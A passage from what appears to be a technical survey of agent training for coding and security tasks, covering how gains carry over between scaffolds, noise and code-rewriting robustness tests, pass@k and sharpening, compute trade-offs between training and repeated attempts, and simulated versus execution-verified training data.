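The gains that carried over were mainly in fixing bugs. With all 5,016 trajectories, the original model succeeded 578 times in three runs over the 500 tasks, and the final version succeeded 718 times. Of the 140 additional successes, 121 were already in place when the agent finished its first fix, and 19 came from later testing and revision. Once each version had about 200 trajectories, the one that had been through only the first stage performed about as well as the final one, so reinforcement learning may not account for most of the gain.

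Yang, Liu and colleagues asked the same question about Nemotron-Cascade 2 and measured the model on SWE-bench Verified immediately before and after reinforcement learning in an agentless workflow. Most of their training tasks had no working environment, so they used another language model to judge the repairs.

| Scaffold | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless Mini | Average of four attempts | 41.9% | 44.3% |
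| Agentless Mini | At least one of four succeeds | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenHands | Average of four attempts | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| OpenHands | At least one of four succeeds | 64.2% | 65.0% |

They conclude that better code repair can generalise across scaffolds. The direction of the results is consistent with this, but a one-point rise in OpenHands is only five tasks out of 500 and could plausibly be due to chance. In a separate preliminary test, adding agentless examples to the fine-tuning data raised the OpenHands score from 48.9% to 49.9%. Two small gains are somewhat more convincing than one, but OpenHands wasn't an unseen scaffold, because the fine-tuning data already contained OpenHands trajectories. In Kimi-Dev, too, the strong result came after training in the scaffold used for the test. Neither study shows a large gain carrying over in full to a scaffold the model had never used.

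### Training in several scaffolds

If models learn habits specific to one scaffold, developers can train them in several. The Qwen Team found during intermediate training that trajectories from one scaffold helped much less in another. Training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands, but training in OpenHands, which is highly specialised for software engineering, transferred poorly to SWE-agent.

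The team therefore collected trajectories in six scaffolds: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. It also varied the format of the tool calls. The same request to open a file can appear as JSON, XML, or something resembling a line of Python or TypeScript. A model trained on only one format may memorise its punctuation instead of learning when to open a file. With the amount of training data held constant, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of formats increased.

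On SWE-bench Verified, the finished model scored almost the same in all three scaffolds that the team tested:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |

The model scored about the same in all three scaffolds, but all three were in its training data. The scores show that one model can learn to work in several scaffolds, which is useful, but not that it would do as well in a scaffold it wasn't trained in.

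The same model's scores are also uneven across scaffolds on other tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, it scored 62.8%, 56.2% and 64.3% in the three scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 34.2% or 36.2% in Terminus 2, depending on the format of the tool calls, and 25.8% in Qwen Code. So training in several scaffolds makes a model less dependent on any one of them, but this effect is clearest on the kind of task the model practised most.

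The format test that GLM-4.7 failed gives some further support. Qwen3-Coder-Next correctly formatted between 83% and 98% of its calls for each of the five scaffolds. However, the Qwen Team designed that test and used in-house benchmarks to guide training, so its own model had an advantage. A correctly formatted call can also still be the wrong one to make.

### Noisy tools and rewritten code

An agent can also meet familiar tasks and tools in unfamiliar conditions. A command may time out, a file may be truncated, or a user may change their request. Training only in clean environments rarely exposes agents to these problems.

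In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults during reinforcement learning. They used a language model to make some simulated users vague or inconsistent and to alter some tool results so that they were missing, truncated or misleading. At most half of the attempts contained faults. The researchers added more faults, and more severe ones, only when the agent's success rate with faults came within five points of its rate without them.

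They also computed advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose the model passes three of four clean attempts and one of four noisy ones. If all eight attempts formed one group, each success would get an advantage of +1. With separate groups, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each clean success gets +0.58, so training puts more weight on coping with faults.

Chen, Cai and colleagues built their method on GSPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, so GSPO alone is the fair baseline. On six sets of noisy tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 2 to 7 points higher when trained with added noise than when trained with GSPO alone. On airline customer service, the untrained model scored 31.5%, GSPO raised this to 39.0%, and training with noise raised it to 46.0%. They also report gains on clean benchmarks, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to handle the faults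 it had practised on. All the tasks involved services such as retail, travel and food delivery, so it is untested here whether coding agents, which meet similar faults, would gain as much.

Small changes to a program's text can test what a model has learned. Renaming a variable, or negating a condition and swapping its two branches, shouldn't affect an agent that repairs bugs because it understands the program, but should lower the success rate of one that relies on code looking familiar.

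*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrote code using 14 kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour. It tested four models in two scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every original task 20 times and each of its 20 rewritten versions once. The changes targeted about 7% of the lines, always including some in the files that needed repair. Some changes added unused code containing words from the bug report, which an agent would find when it searched for those words.

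The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the fall was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The agents therefore keep most of their ability under superficial changes. But the rewriting was random, and a deliberate search could probably find more damaging changes. The rewriting also raised costs by up to 22.9% on the tasks the agents still solved.

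How much a model lost depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. Averaged over the four models, the loss was smaller in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler scaffold, on both benchmarks. These results show that a model's robustness in one scaffold is a poor guide to its robustness in another. The study doesn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show that training caused the weakness. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found a similar weakness in security agents, which were surprisingly susceptible to ordinary changes in code.

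### Models and scaffolds tuned together

A laboratory that makes both a model and a coding product can co-optimise them by training the model inside the product's scaffold, observing where it fails, adjusting the scaffold, and training again. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works with the available tools. If the scaffold runs the tests after every edit, for example, the model gets little reward for learning to run them itself. It may then submit broken repairs in a scaffold that leaves testing to the model.

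Published work documents parts of this process. Yang, Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning inside OpenHands, with up to 200 turns per attempt, and in their main results they report a SWE-bench Verified score only for OpenHands. That score is 50.2%, about the same as after the agentless stage, so training in the test scaffold doesn't guarantee a visible gain. OpenAI's models improved on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's own context management, which is probably another example of this process.

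To measure how well a model fits its developer's scaffold, one has to allow for the scaffold's general quality. A second model provides the comparison:

```
home advantage = (own model, home scaffold − own model, outside scaffold)
               − (other model, home scaffold − other model, outside scaffold)
```

The Qwen Team's Terminal-Bench 2.0 results allow a rough estimate of the home advantage in Qwen Code, with Terminus 2 and its XML format as the outside scaffold. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 8.4 points lower in Qwen Code than in Terminus 2, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 14.6 points lower. The home advantage is therefore −1.7 points relative to Opus and +6.2 relative to Sonnet, so there is no clear advantage. Terminus was also in the Qwen model's training data, so it wasn't a true outside scaffold.

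Anthropic's models also scored higher outside Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 58.4% in Terminus 2 and 53.9% in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.7% and 41.6%. A developer's own scaffold isn't reliably the best one for its model, as METR also found with its longer tasks.

Even without a consistent home advantage, a score measures the model and scaffold together. In the comparison that Yang, Wang and colleagues compiled in 2025, six models have scores from their developers' in-house scaffolds, including GPT-5 at 74.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% in SWE-agent. As with the Terminal-Bench 3.0 entries, the 2.2-point difference can't be credited to the model alone. Someone who runs an open-weight model in a different scaffold can't count on getting the published score.

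### Specialised models and their successors

Newer general models can also overtake a specialised model, as quickly happened to small specialised models for software repair. The SWE-bench Verified scores below come from the tables in Kimi-Dev and Nemotron-Cascade 2.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM | 2025 | 32B | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2025 | 32B | OpenHands | 42.2% |
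| Kimi-Dev, after SWE-agent training | September 2025 | 72B | SWE-agent | 48.6% |
| Devstral-Small-2507 | July 2025 | 24B | OpenHands | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2025 | 480B | OpenHands | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 35B | OpenHands | 69.2% |

The general model in the last row beat the previous year's specialised 32B models by at least 27 points and nearly matched a specialised model with almost 14 times as many parameters. The developers may have used different turn limits and other settings, but these are unlikely to explain a 27-point gap.

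General models now get agent training too, so their lead isn't evidence against it. Yang, Liu and colleagues, whose own model trails Qwen3.5 by 19 points on this test, take the gap as a sign that they need stronger pretraining and more reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Training an older model on a few thousand trajectories is no longer enough to keep it ahead.

Where general models have had less practice, a specialist can hold its lead for longer. Security looked like such a case in 2025. The Cyber-Zero experiments include two generations of Qwen models, with and without the same security training:

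| Approximate size | Qwen2.5, trained | Qwen3, untrained | Qwen3, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or 8B | 16.8% | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| 14B | 25.7% | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| 32B | 27.9% | 22.0% | 33.4% |

At every size, Qwen2.5 with security training beat the newer Qwen3 without it, but Qwen3 with the same training beat both. At 32B, the training added 4.6 points to Qwen2.5 and 11.4 to Qwen3, although at 14B it added slightly more to Qwen2.5. These scores date from 2025, and general models have since become much better at security.

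A developer can therefore reuse the trajectories to train each new base model instead of collecting new ones. They will stop helping once a new base model, before any further training, outperforms the teacher that produced them. An executable environment stays useful for longer, since a stronger teacher can attempt the same tasks and produce new trajectories.

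## What training and repeated attempts buy for the same compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a model to succeed more often, or to run more attempts at each task with the untrained model. If training only raises the success rate on tasks the model could already solve, extra attempts can replace it, and the better choice is whichever takes less compute to reach the same success rate. But if training lets the model solve tasks it could not solve before, no number of attempts by the untrained model will match it.

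### Comparing the curves before and after training

Researchers can separate these effects by comparing a model's pass@k before and after training as *k* grows. If the untrained model catches up, training only made existing solutions more frequent, which is called sharpening. If the trained model stays ahead, training probably added some ability.

Suppose an agent faces 100 bugs. Before training, it repairs each of 40 bugs in 54% of attempts, each of another 40 in 1%, and the last 20 never, so its pass@1 is 22%. After training, it repairs each of the first 40 in 80% of attempts and the other 60 never, which raises pass@1 to 32%. But with 256 attempts per bug, the untrained agent would repair about 77 bugs and the trained one only 40.

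Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

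Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation for the untrained model's success over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve. The untrained model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is unlikely to succeed because a solution must pass every unit test.

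The training method helps explain the result. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Training also makes common solutions more probable, which can crowd out rare ones. To test whether this loss of variety explained the whole result, Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output more random. It still fell behind at large *k*, so lower variety was only part of the cause.

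By contrast, a 7B model distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed above its untrained version across the whole curve. The finding about reinforcement learning therefore doesn't count against gains like those of Terminal-Universe, where a strong teacher supplied the solutions.

Later work found that combining reinforcement learning with worked solutions could extend the range of problems a model solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Cai and colleagues then identified the problems that each model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256. They showed the model a teacher's worked solutions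 to a few of these, then continued reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before training.

The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, so the improvement can't all be due to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. But pass@256 fell during Yue and colleagues' longer runs, so training length can't be the only factor.

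### Agents that take many turns

The programming problems in the 2025 study required a complete program in one response. Yue and colleagues suggested that multi-turn interaction might change the result, and two 2026 studies tested this on agents.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest category had 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the untrained model solved 77, a copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a copy trained to imitate expert trajectories solved 73. With a single attempt, the untrained model was slightly ahead of the reinforcement-learning copy, 36.3% to 33.5%. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, where the reinforcement-learning model leads with one attempt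 and the untrained model leads with many.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged the set of questions the agent could solve, but their evidence for this is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model didn't, and missed one that the untrained model solved. If each of these six questions had a 50% chance of being solved by the trained model alone and a 50% chance of being solved by the untrained model alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time, so 64 failures don't show that the model can't solve the question.

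The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, although both copies of the model trained on the same 200 questions. Imitation also made the agent's searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model produced about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the reinforcement-learning copy about 46 and the imitating copy about 15. Zhai and colleagues built the expert trajectories from the dataset's annotations rather than from a strong model's reasoning, which may be why imitation narrowed this model's range while distillation widened that of the model Yue and colleagues tested.

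In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used four interactive benchmarks, including multi-turn programming and database queries. The models trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but their lead depended on the number of turns allowed. With eight attempts per task and a tight limit on turns, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the model without this training was ahead.

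To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations partway through a task and scored their next actions. In programming, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers had just inserted an error. It then completed the task in 38.5% of these cases, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. This supports the claim that training teaches agents to recover from mistakes, and recovery takes extra turns. Varying the turn limit during training improved results under both tight and generous limits.

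On long tasks, new ability is hard to distinguish from sharper sampling. Suppose a repair takes 20 correct steps in a row. If the untrained model takes each correct step with probability 0.6, it completes the repair about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts. One could call this change sharpening, because every step was already likely before training. But at 0.03 GPU-hours per attempt, the untrained model would take about 820 GPU-hours to complete one repair, so for most purposes it can't do the task.

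Zhu and colleagues found something similar on Terminal-Bench. The untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions only somewhat lower probabilities than its own actions, but the differences accumulated, making the trained model's complete trajectories far less likely. There is still little evidence for coding agents at large *k*. The published figures for Nemotron-Cascade 2, for example, stop at four attempts, too few to show whether the curves would cross.

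### Why further attempts buy less

*Large Language Monkeys* is the source of a widely used formula for repeated attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) models the logarithm of the share of tasks solved as a power of the number of attempts, and acknowledges that the fits are inexact. Wei and colleagues write the formula as

pass@k ≈ exp(a · k^(−b))

Here *a* is negative and *b* is positive. (Their paper gives *b* as negative, which must be a slip, since success would then fall as attempts increased.) With a = −1.51 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

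| Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | – |
| 4 | 47% | 25 points |
| 16 | 69% | 22 points |
| 64 | 83% | 14 points |
| 256 | 91% | 8 points |

The last row uses 192 more attempts per task than the one above it. If every task had the same 22% chance of being solved on each attempt, 16 attempts would solve 98% of them. Real curves rise more slowly because some tasks are harder than others. The agent solves the easy ones within a few attempts, and later attempts go to the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the curve's shape to this spread in single-attempt success rates, especially to the share of very hard tasks.

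*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that if the share of unsolved tasks falls in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts, halving that share requires 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is four times as many when α is 0.5 and 32 times as many when α is 0.2.

The fitted curve also approaches 100%, so it can't describe a benchmark where the model can't solve some tasks. A test with few attempts per task won't show how many such tasks there are. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that when each task gets *n* attempts, the results only partly determine pass@k for any *k* above *n*, no matter how many tasks the benchmark has. An agent with a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail 12 times in a row about 99% of the time, so 12 attempts barely distinguish it from an agent with no chance. Over 1,000 attempts, though, it would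 succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

### Reliable checks and fresh starts

An operator can use a successful attempt only if a verifier identifies it, and unit tests accept some wrong repairs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines how such false positives limit repeated attempts. Suppose correct repairs always pass the tests, 5% of wrong ones also pass, and the agent stops at the first repair that passes. About 15% of accepted repairs will be wrong for a bug that the agent repairs correctly in 22% of attempts, compared with 83% for a bug that it repairs correctly in 1% of attempts. Allowing more attempts doesn't improve these proportions, and most of the extra attempts go to the hard bugs.

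Training can make the problem worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed set of checks, and advises remeasuring the verifier's error rate whenever the model changes. Adding more language models as judges doesn't reliably help, because judges that miss the same errors can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer.

Repeated attempts also require resetting the environment, which may not be possible in a live system. Wei and colleagues use "stateful" for environments where the effects of earlier actions persist, and they assume that an agent gets only one attempt in them. Training has an advantage there because a trained model is more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

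### When training pays for itself

An agent with success probability *p* needs 1/p independent attempts on average to solve a task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore defines the expected cost of one solution as

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / p

Suppose developers train a bug-repair agent for 6 GPU-hours, which raises its success rate from 22% to 32%. Each attempt uses 0.03 GPU-hours.

```
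before training:  0.03 / 0.22   = 0.136 GPU-hours per solved task
after training:   0.03 / 0.32   = 0.094
saving:           0.136 − 0.094 = 0.043 (from unrounded figures)
break-even:       6 / 0.0426    = about 141 solved tasks
```

A developer who expects to solve fewer than 141 tasks should spend compute on repeated attempts, and one who expects to solve many more should train. The 6 GPU-hours counted for training must include everything it requires, such as the attempts that supplied the training data.

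The calculation assumes that training doesn't change the compute used per attempt, but reinforcement learning can lengthen attempts, as it did for Qwen3-Coder-Next. In this example, if training raises the compute per attempt by more than about 45%, it never saves as much compute as it uses.

The calculation also uses the same 22% chance of repair for every bug, which is a more serious problem. Suppose instead that the untrained agent repairs 40 of every 100 bugs in 55% of attempts and can't repair the other 60. The average is still 22%, but the expected compute needed to repair one of the 60 is infinite. The operator doesn't know which bugs these are, so they have to limit the attempts on every bug. With a limit of 10, the 60 bugs use 18 GPU-hours without any being repaired.

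Training could raise the average to 32% either by increasing the success rate on the same 40 bugs to 80%, or by leaving that rate at 55% and bringing 20 of the impossible bugs up to 50%.

| Agent, with up to 10 attempts per bug | Solved per 100 bugs | GPU-hours per 100 bugs | GPU-hours per solved bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 20.2 | 0.50 |
| Trained, better at the same bugs | 40 | 19.5 | 0.49 |
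| Trained, able to repair 20 more | 60 | 15.4 | 0.26 |

If training only makes the agent better at bugs it could already repair, the compute saved makes up for the 6 GPU-hours of training after about 880 bugs. If the trained agent can repair 20 more bugs, the savings make up for training after about 125, and the developer gets repairs that the untrained agent could not have produced in any number of attempts. Pass@1 is the same in both cases, so a developer has to look at individual tasks over many attempts to know which case applies.

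### Five ways to spend eight GPU-hours

*The “Bubble” of Risk*, by Wei and colleagues, compares training security agents with other uses of the same compute. It tests how far someone could improve one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with 8 hours on an H100 GPU and no help from people or stronger models. The paper puts the cost at less than $36. It calls computation before an agent's use adaptation-time compute, and computation during use deployment-time compute.

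Wei and colleagues made the main comparison on InterCode-CTF, the high-school-level set. They removed 10 faulty challenges, used 54 for development and kept 36 for testing. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test challenges in a single attempt, and the best method raised that rate by more than 40%.

Wei and colleagues say in the published abstract that the 40% gain is "relative to the baseline", which means the score rose from about 58% to about 81%. A gain of 40 percentage points would have brought it to 98%. Their counts of unsolved challenges are consistent with the relative reading, with 81% solved after ten rounds of prompt refinement. The gain is thus about 23 points, or roughly eight more challenges out of 36.

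The counts in the appendix allow a comparison of all five methods, though not at exactly equal cost:

| Method | Needs resets? | Average unsolved, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Unimproved agent, one attempt | No | 16.2 |
| More rounds in one attempt (30, not 20) | No | 15.1 |
| Self-training, lighter version | No | 16.8 |
| Self-training, heavier version | No | 16.6 |
| Workflow refinement | No | 13.2 |
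| Repeated sampling, 10 attempts | Yes | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement, 10 attempts | Yes | 6.7 |

Wei and colleagues report that prompt refinement gave the best result within the budget when the agent could reset the environment. It was about 0.9 challenges ahead of plain repetition at five attempts and only about 0.3 ahead at ten. With so few challenges, the ranking of these two methods is uncertain, but both clearly did much better than any method limited to one attempt.

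The study reports no best method for the case without resets. Workflow refinement solved the most challenges, raising the share solved from 55% to 63% in these counts, a relative gain of about 15%. Two rounds of refinement would take about 5.5 GPU-hours at the rates given in the paper. Nine rounds would take about 20 GPU-hours and did no better. Increasing the number of rounds allowed per attempt stopped helping at 40, which would use about 2.5 GPU-hours. The gain of over 40% therefore depends on being able to start again after a failure.

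The results for self-training are mixed. The model trained on 33 of its own successful trajectories. Wei and colleagues report that with lighter training, it beat the untrained model at every number of attempts they plotted for the test set. But the appendix counts show slightly more failures after training than before. Any single-attempt gain was evidently too small to measure reliably on 36 challenges. Heavier training improved single-attempt results on the development challenges but worsened results at larger *k* on both sets, much like the sharpening that Yue and colleagues saw. The model also got stuck repeating itself about twice as often.

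This agent seems to have had little to gain from longer attempts on the harder benchmarks. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds reduced the average number of unsolved challenges from 18.7 to 15.1 of 36 on InterCode-CTF, but only from 194.9 to 193.2 of 200 on NYU CTF Bench and from 38.0 to 37.5 of 40 on Cybench. The 40% gain comes from a set on which the agent already solved more than half the challenges, and the model is now old.

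The small test set also favoured deployment-time compute. Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, including 4.3 for the training itself, which left enough for at most three further attempts per challenge. The same budget allowed up to 33 attempts with repeated sampling or 15 with prompt refinement. Someone with thousands of similar challenges could spread the compute used for self-training over all of them, while repeated sampling and prompt refinement would use about as much compute again for every new batch.

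## Whether training data must be verified by execution

Execution-verified trajectories are hard to collect. Wu, Li and colleagues could build working containers for only about 17% of the repositories they had selected for quality, and most of the tasks they generated never yielded a verified trajectory. If agents learn equally well from data that is easier to collect, most of this work is unnecessary, and many more people could train a capable agent.

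The most serious objection to training on data that hasn't been verified by execution is that simulated trajectories can contain false results. Suppose an agent edits the equation solver and runs the tests, but a language model simulates the computer's output. The simulated output shows every test passing, when on a real computer the edit would have crashed the program because of a missing import. A student model trained on this trajectory learns to imitate the broken repair and the confident closing message that follows it.

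In the notation for the agent loop, a real environment and a simulator produce the output *o* in different ways:

```
real:       s_t, o_t = Execute(s_{t-1}, a_t)
simulated:  o_t      = a model's guess, given the conversation and a_t
```

Unlike a container, which stores every file exactly, the simulator keeps no state *s*. It generates each output from the conversation alone, so an output may contradict one from ten commands earlier.

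Training usually leaves the environment's outputs out of the loss, so the student doesn't directly learn to write false outputs. It can still learn to expect them, because it imitates actions that only make sense after those outputs and reasoning that may treat them as fact. Even rare errors add up over a long session. If 2% of invented outputs were impossible on a real computer, about 55% of 40-turn trajectories would contain at least one.

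### Four meanings of "unverified"

Researchers use "unverified" for several different problems:

- Invented outputs: a language model made up what the computer returned.
- Unchecked success: the outputs are real, but nobody confirmed that the attempt solved the task.
- A faulty verifier: a check took place, but it accepts some wrong solutions or rejects some right ones.
- An untrusted source: a stranger supplied the task, the trajectory or the text behind it, and may have tampered with it.

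A trajectory can have one of these problems without the others. For example, even a failed repair has real outputs if it was run in a real container, and a trajectory from a malicious contributor can pass every test.

Recent studies relax different parts of the execution check. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen et al., 2026, Allen Institute for AI) compares two repairs with each other instead of running tests. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad et al., 2026, NVIDIA) begins with attempts in which the agent is not allowed to run code.

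| Training data | Outputs in the trajectories | Check on success |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Invented by a language model | Match with a flag that the simulator knew |
| CTF-Dojo | Real | Match with a flag in a real environment |
| SWE-ZERO | Real, but only from reading, searching and editing files | None |
| SWE-HERO | Real, including test results | None |
| SERA | Real | Overlap with an earlier repair by the same model |
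| Wu, Li and colleagues | Real | Test code run on the final state |

Only Cyber-Zero's training data contains simulated outputs. Results from the other datasets can therefore show whether agents need to train on confirmed successes, but not whether training on simulated outputs is safe.

### A language model plays the terminal

Zhuo and colleagues designed Cyber-Zero for security challenges that no longer have a working environment. Competition organisers usually shut down their servers after the event, but participants often publish write-ups of their solutions. The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges, leaving out competitions that appear in the test sets. One language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, then acted as both the player and the terminal in each session. It had the challenge description when acting as the player, but it had the write-up and the flag only when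 acting as the terminal, where it invented the output of every command.

The terminal could also give a brief hint when the player was stuck. Zhuo and colleagues found that the player struggled to reach the flag without these hints. An attempt counted as a success if the player submitted the exact flag. Further filters checked the format and used a language model to check whether the attempt was consistent with the write-up.

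In a simulated environment, a flag match is much weaker evidence that the commands work than it is in a real one. A real challenge reveals its flag only if the commands work, but a simulator that already has the flag can print it even after a script that would have crashed in a real environment. The match therefore shows only that the session reached the known answer.

The yield suggests that the simulated terminal was more forgiving than real containers. The researchers generated about 18,600 attempts, three per write-up, and about half (9,464) passed all the filters and a length limit. In CTF-Dojo, the same model and a second one worked in real containers, and only about one attempt in eight succeeded. However, the challenges differed, and write-ups were available for every challenge in the simulated terminal but for fewer than a quarter of those in CTF-Dojo.

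The students nevertheless did well in real environments. Zhuo and colleagues list both sets of results in their paper on CTF-Dojo, for the same three Qwen3 models and the same 323 test challenges:

| Model | Before training | After 9,464 simulated trajectories | After 486 execution-verified trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| 14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| 32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

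Training on the simulated data gave the higher score at every model size. The 32B model solved five more challenges after this training, 108 against 103. It solved six more at university level, one fewer at high-school level, and the same number at professional level.

Simulated training also made the models less likely to get stuck. The 32B model repeated an action three times in a row in 7.4% of attempts, down from 17.4% before the training. If the model had often been waiting for outputs that never came, the rate of repetition would probably have risen.

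But simulated data can also be worse than no data. In a separate test, Zhuo and colleagues used a cruder simulation, in which a model wrote each whole session in a single response instead of a player and a terminal taking turns. After training on these sessions, the 8B model solved only 23 of the 323 challenges, down from 43 before any training, and the 14B model solved 38, down from 65. Both also got stuck far more often. The single-response sessions were shorter and contained few failed commands, so the models had little chance to learn what to do after an error. Both simulations had invented outputs, so the harm came from the lack of trial and error.

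### What the comparison with CTF-Dojo supports

CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of Cyber-Zero at 32B with about a twentieth of the trajectories, so its verified data improved the model more per example. Dividing each gain by the amount of data would exaggerate the difference, because the first few hundred examples usually produce the largest gains. Cyber-Zero's intermediate results give a fairer comparison.

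After training on a tenth of the simulated challenges, which would be roughly 950 trajectories, the 14B model scored 58.2% on the high-school set. It scored 60.4% without training and 71.4% after training on the 486 verified trajectories. On the university-level set, the model needed about 3,200 simulated trajectories, one per write-up, to reach the 5.7% it reached with CTF-Dojo's 486. By that measure, one verified trajectory was as effective as six or seven simulated ones, but the estimate is rough because 5.7% of this test set is only 11 challenges.

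These results don't show that unverified data is worse when there is plenty of it. In the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues call execution-based training signals pivotal, but their simulated data produced the better models. Their Cyber-Zero paper suggests that unverified trajectories may fail to capture the reasoning that professional-level challenges require. On Cybench, the professional-level set, the two kinds of training gave equal scores at 8B and 32B, and the model trained on simulated data solved one more challenge at 14B.

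The two training sets also differ in much more than verification:

- Amount: Cyber-Zero has more than 19 times as many trajectories.
- Source: its write-ups come from 543 competitions, while CTF-Dojo draws on 50 and has successes for only 274 challenges.
- Teachers: Cyber-Zero used DeepSeek alone, and CTF-Dojo added Qwen3-Coder, which improved its students.
- Decoding: the Cyber-Zero scores come from one attempt per challenge in which the model always chose its most probable next token. For CTF-Dojo, the researchers sampled three attempts.

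A difference in decoding alone could produce a gap of this size. When Zhuo and colleagues sampled from the Cyber-Zero 14B model, its single-attempt score on the university-level set was 7.7%, compared with 9.9% under the fixed decoding. With the sampled score, its lead over CTF-Dojo on that set falls from 4.2 points to 2.0. The two papers also report identical scores for the untrained models, so the researchers probably measured them once and reused them, which makes CTF-Dojo's gains slightly uncertain.

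A matched experiment would use challenges that have both a working container and a write-up. The same teacher would attempt each one in the real container and with a simulated terminal, with equal access to hints. Researchers would then train copies of one model on equal numbers of successes from the same challenges and test every copy with the same decoding settings. Any consistent difference would come from the simulated terminal's invented outputs. Researchers could also replay the simulated commands in the real containers and count how many sessions would have recovered the flag. With 323 test challenges, chance variation is about 2.6 points for a score near one-third, so a convincing result would need several training runs on each kind of data.

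### Training without running the code, then with it

Ludwig and colleagues avoid invented outputs. In the first stage, SWE-ZERO, the agent works in a sandbox that contains the real repository but none of the software needed to run it. The agent can read, search and edit files, and gets real outputs from these commands, but it can't reproduce the bug or test its repair. All the tasks share one sandbox image, so the researchers could use projects that nobody had managed to package in a working container.

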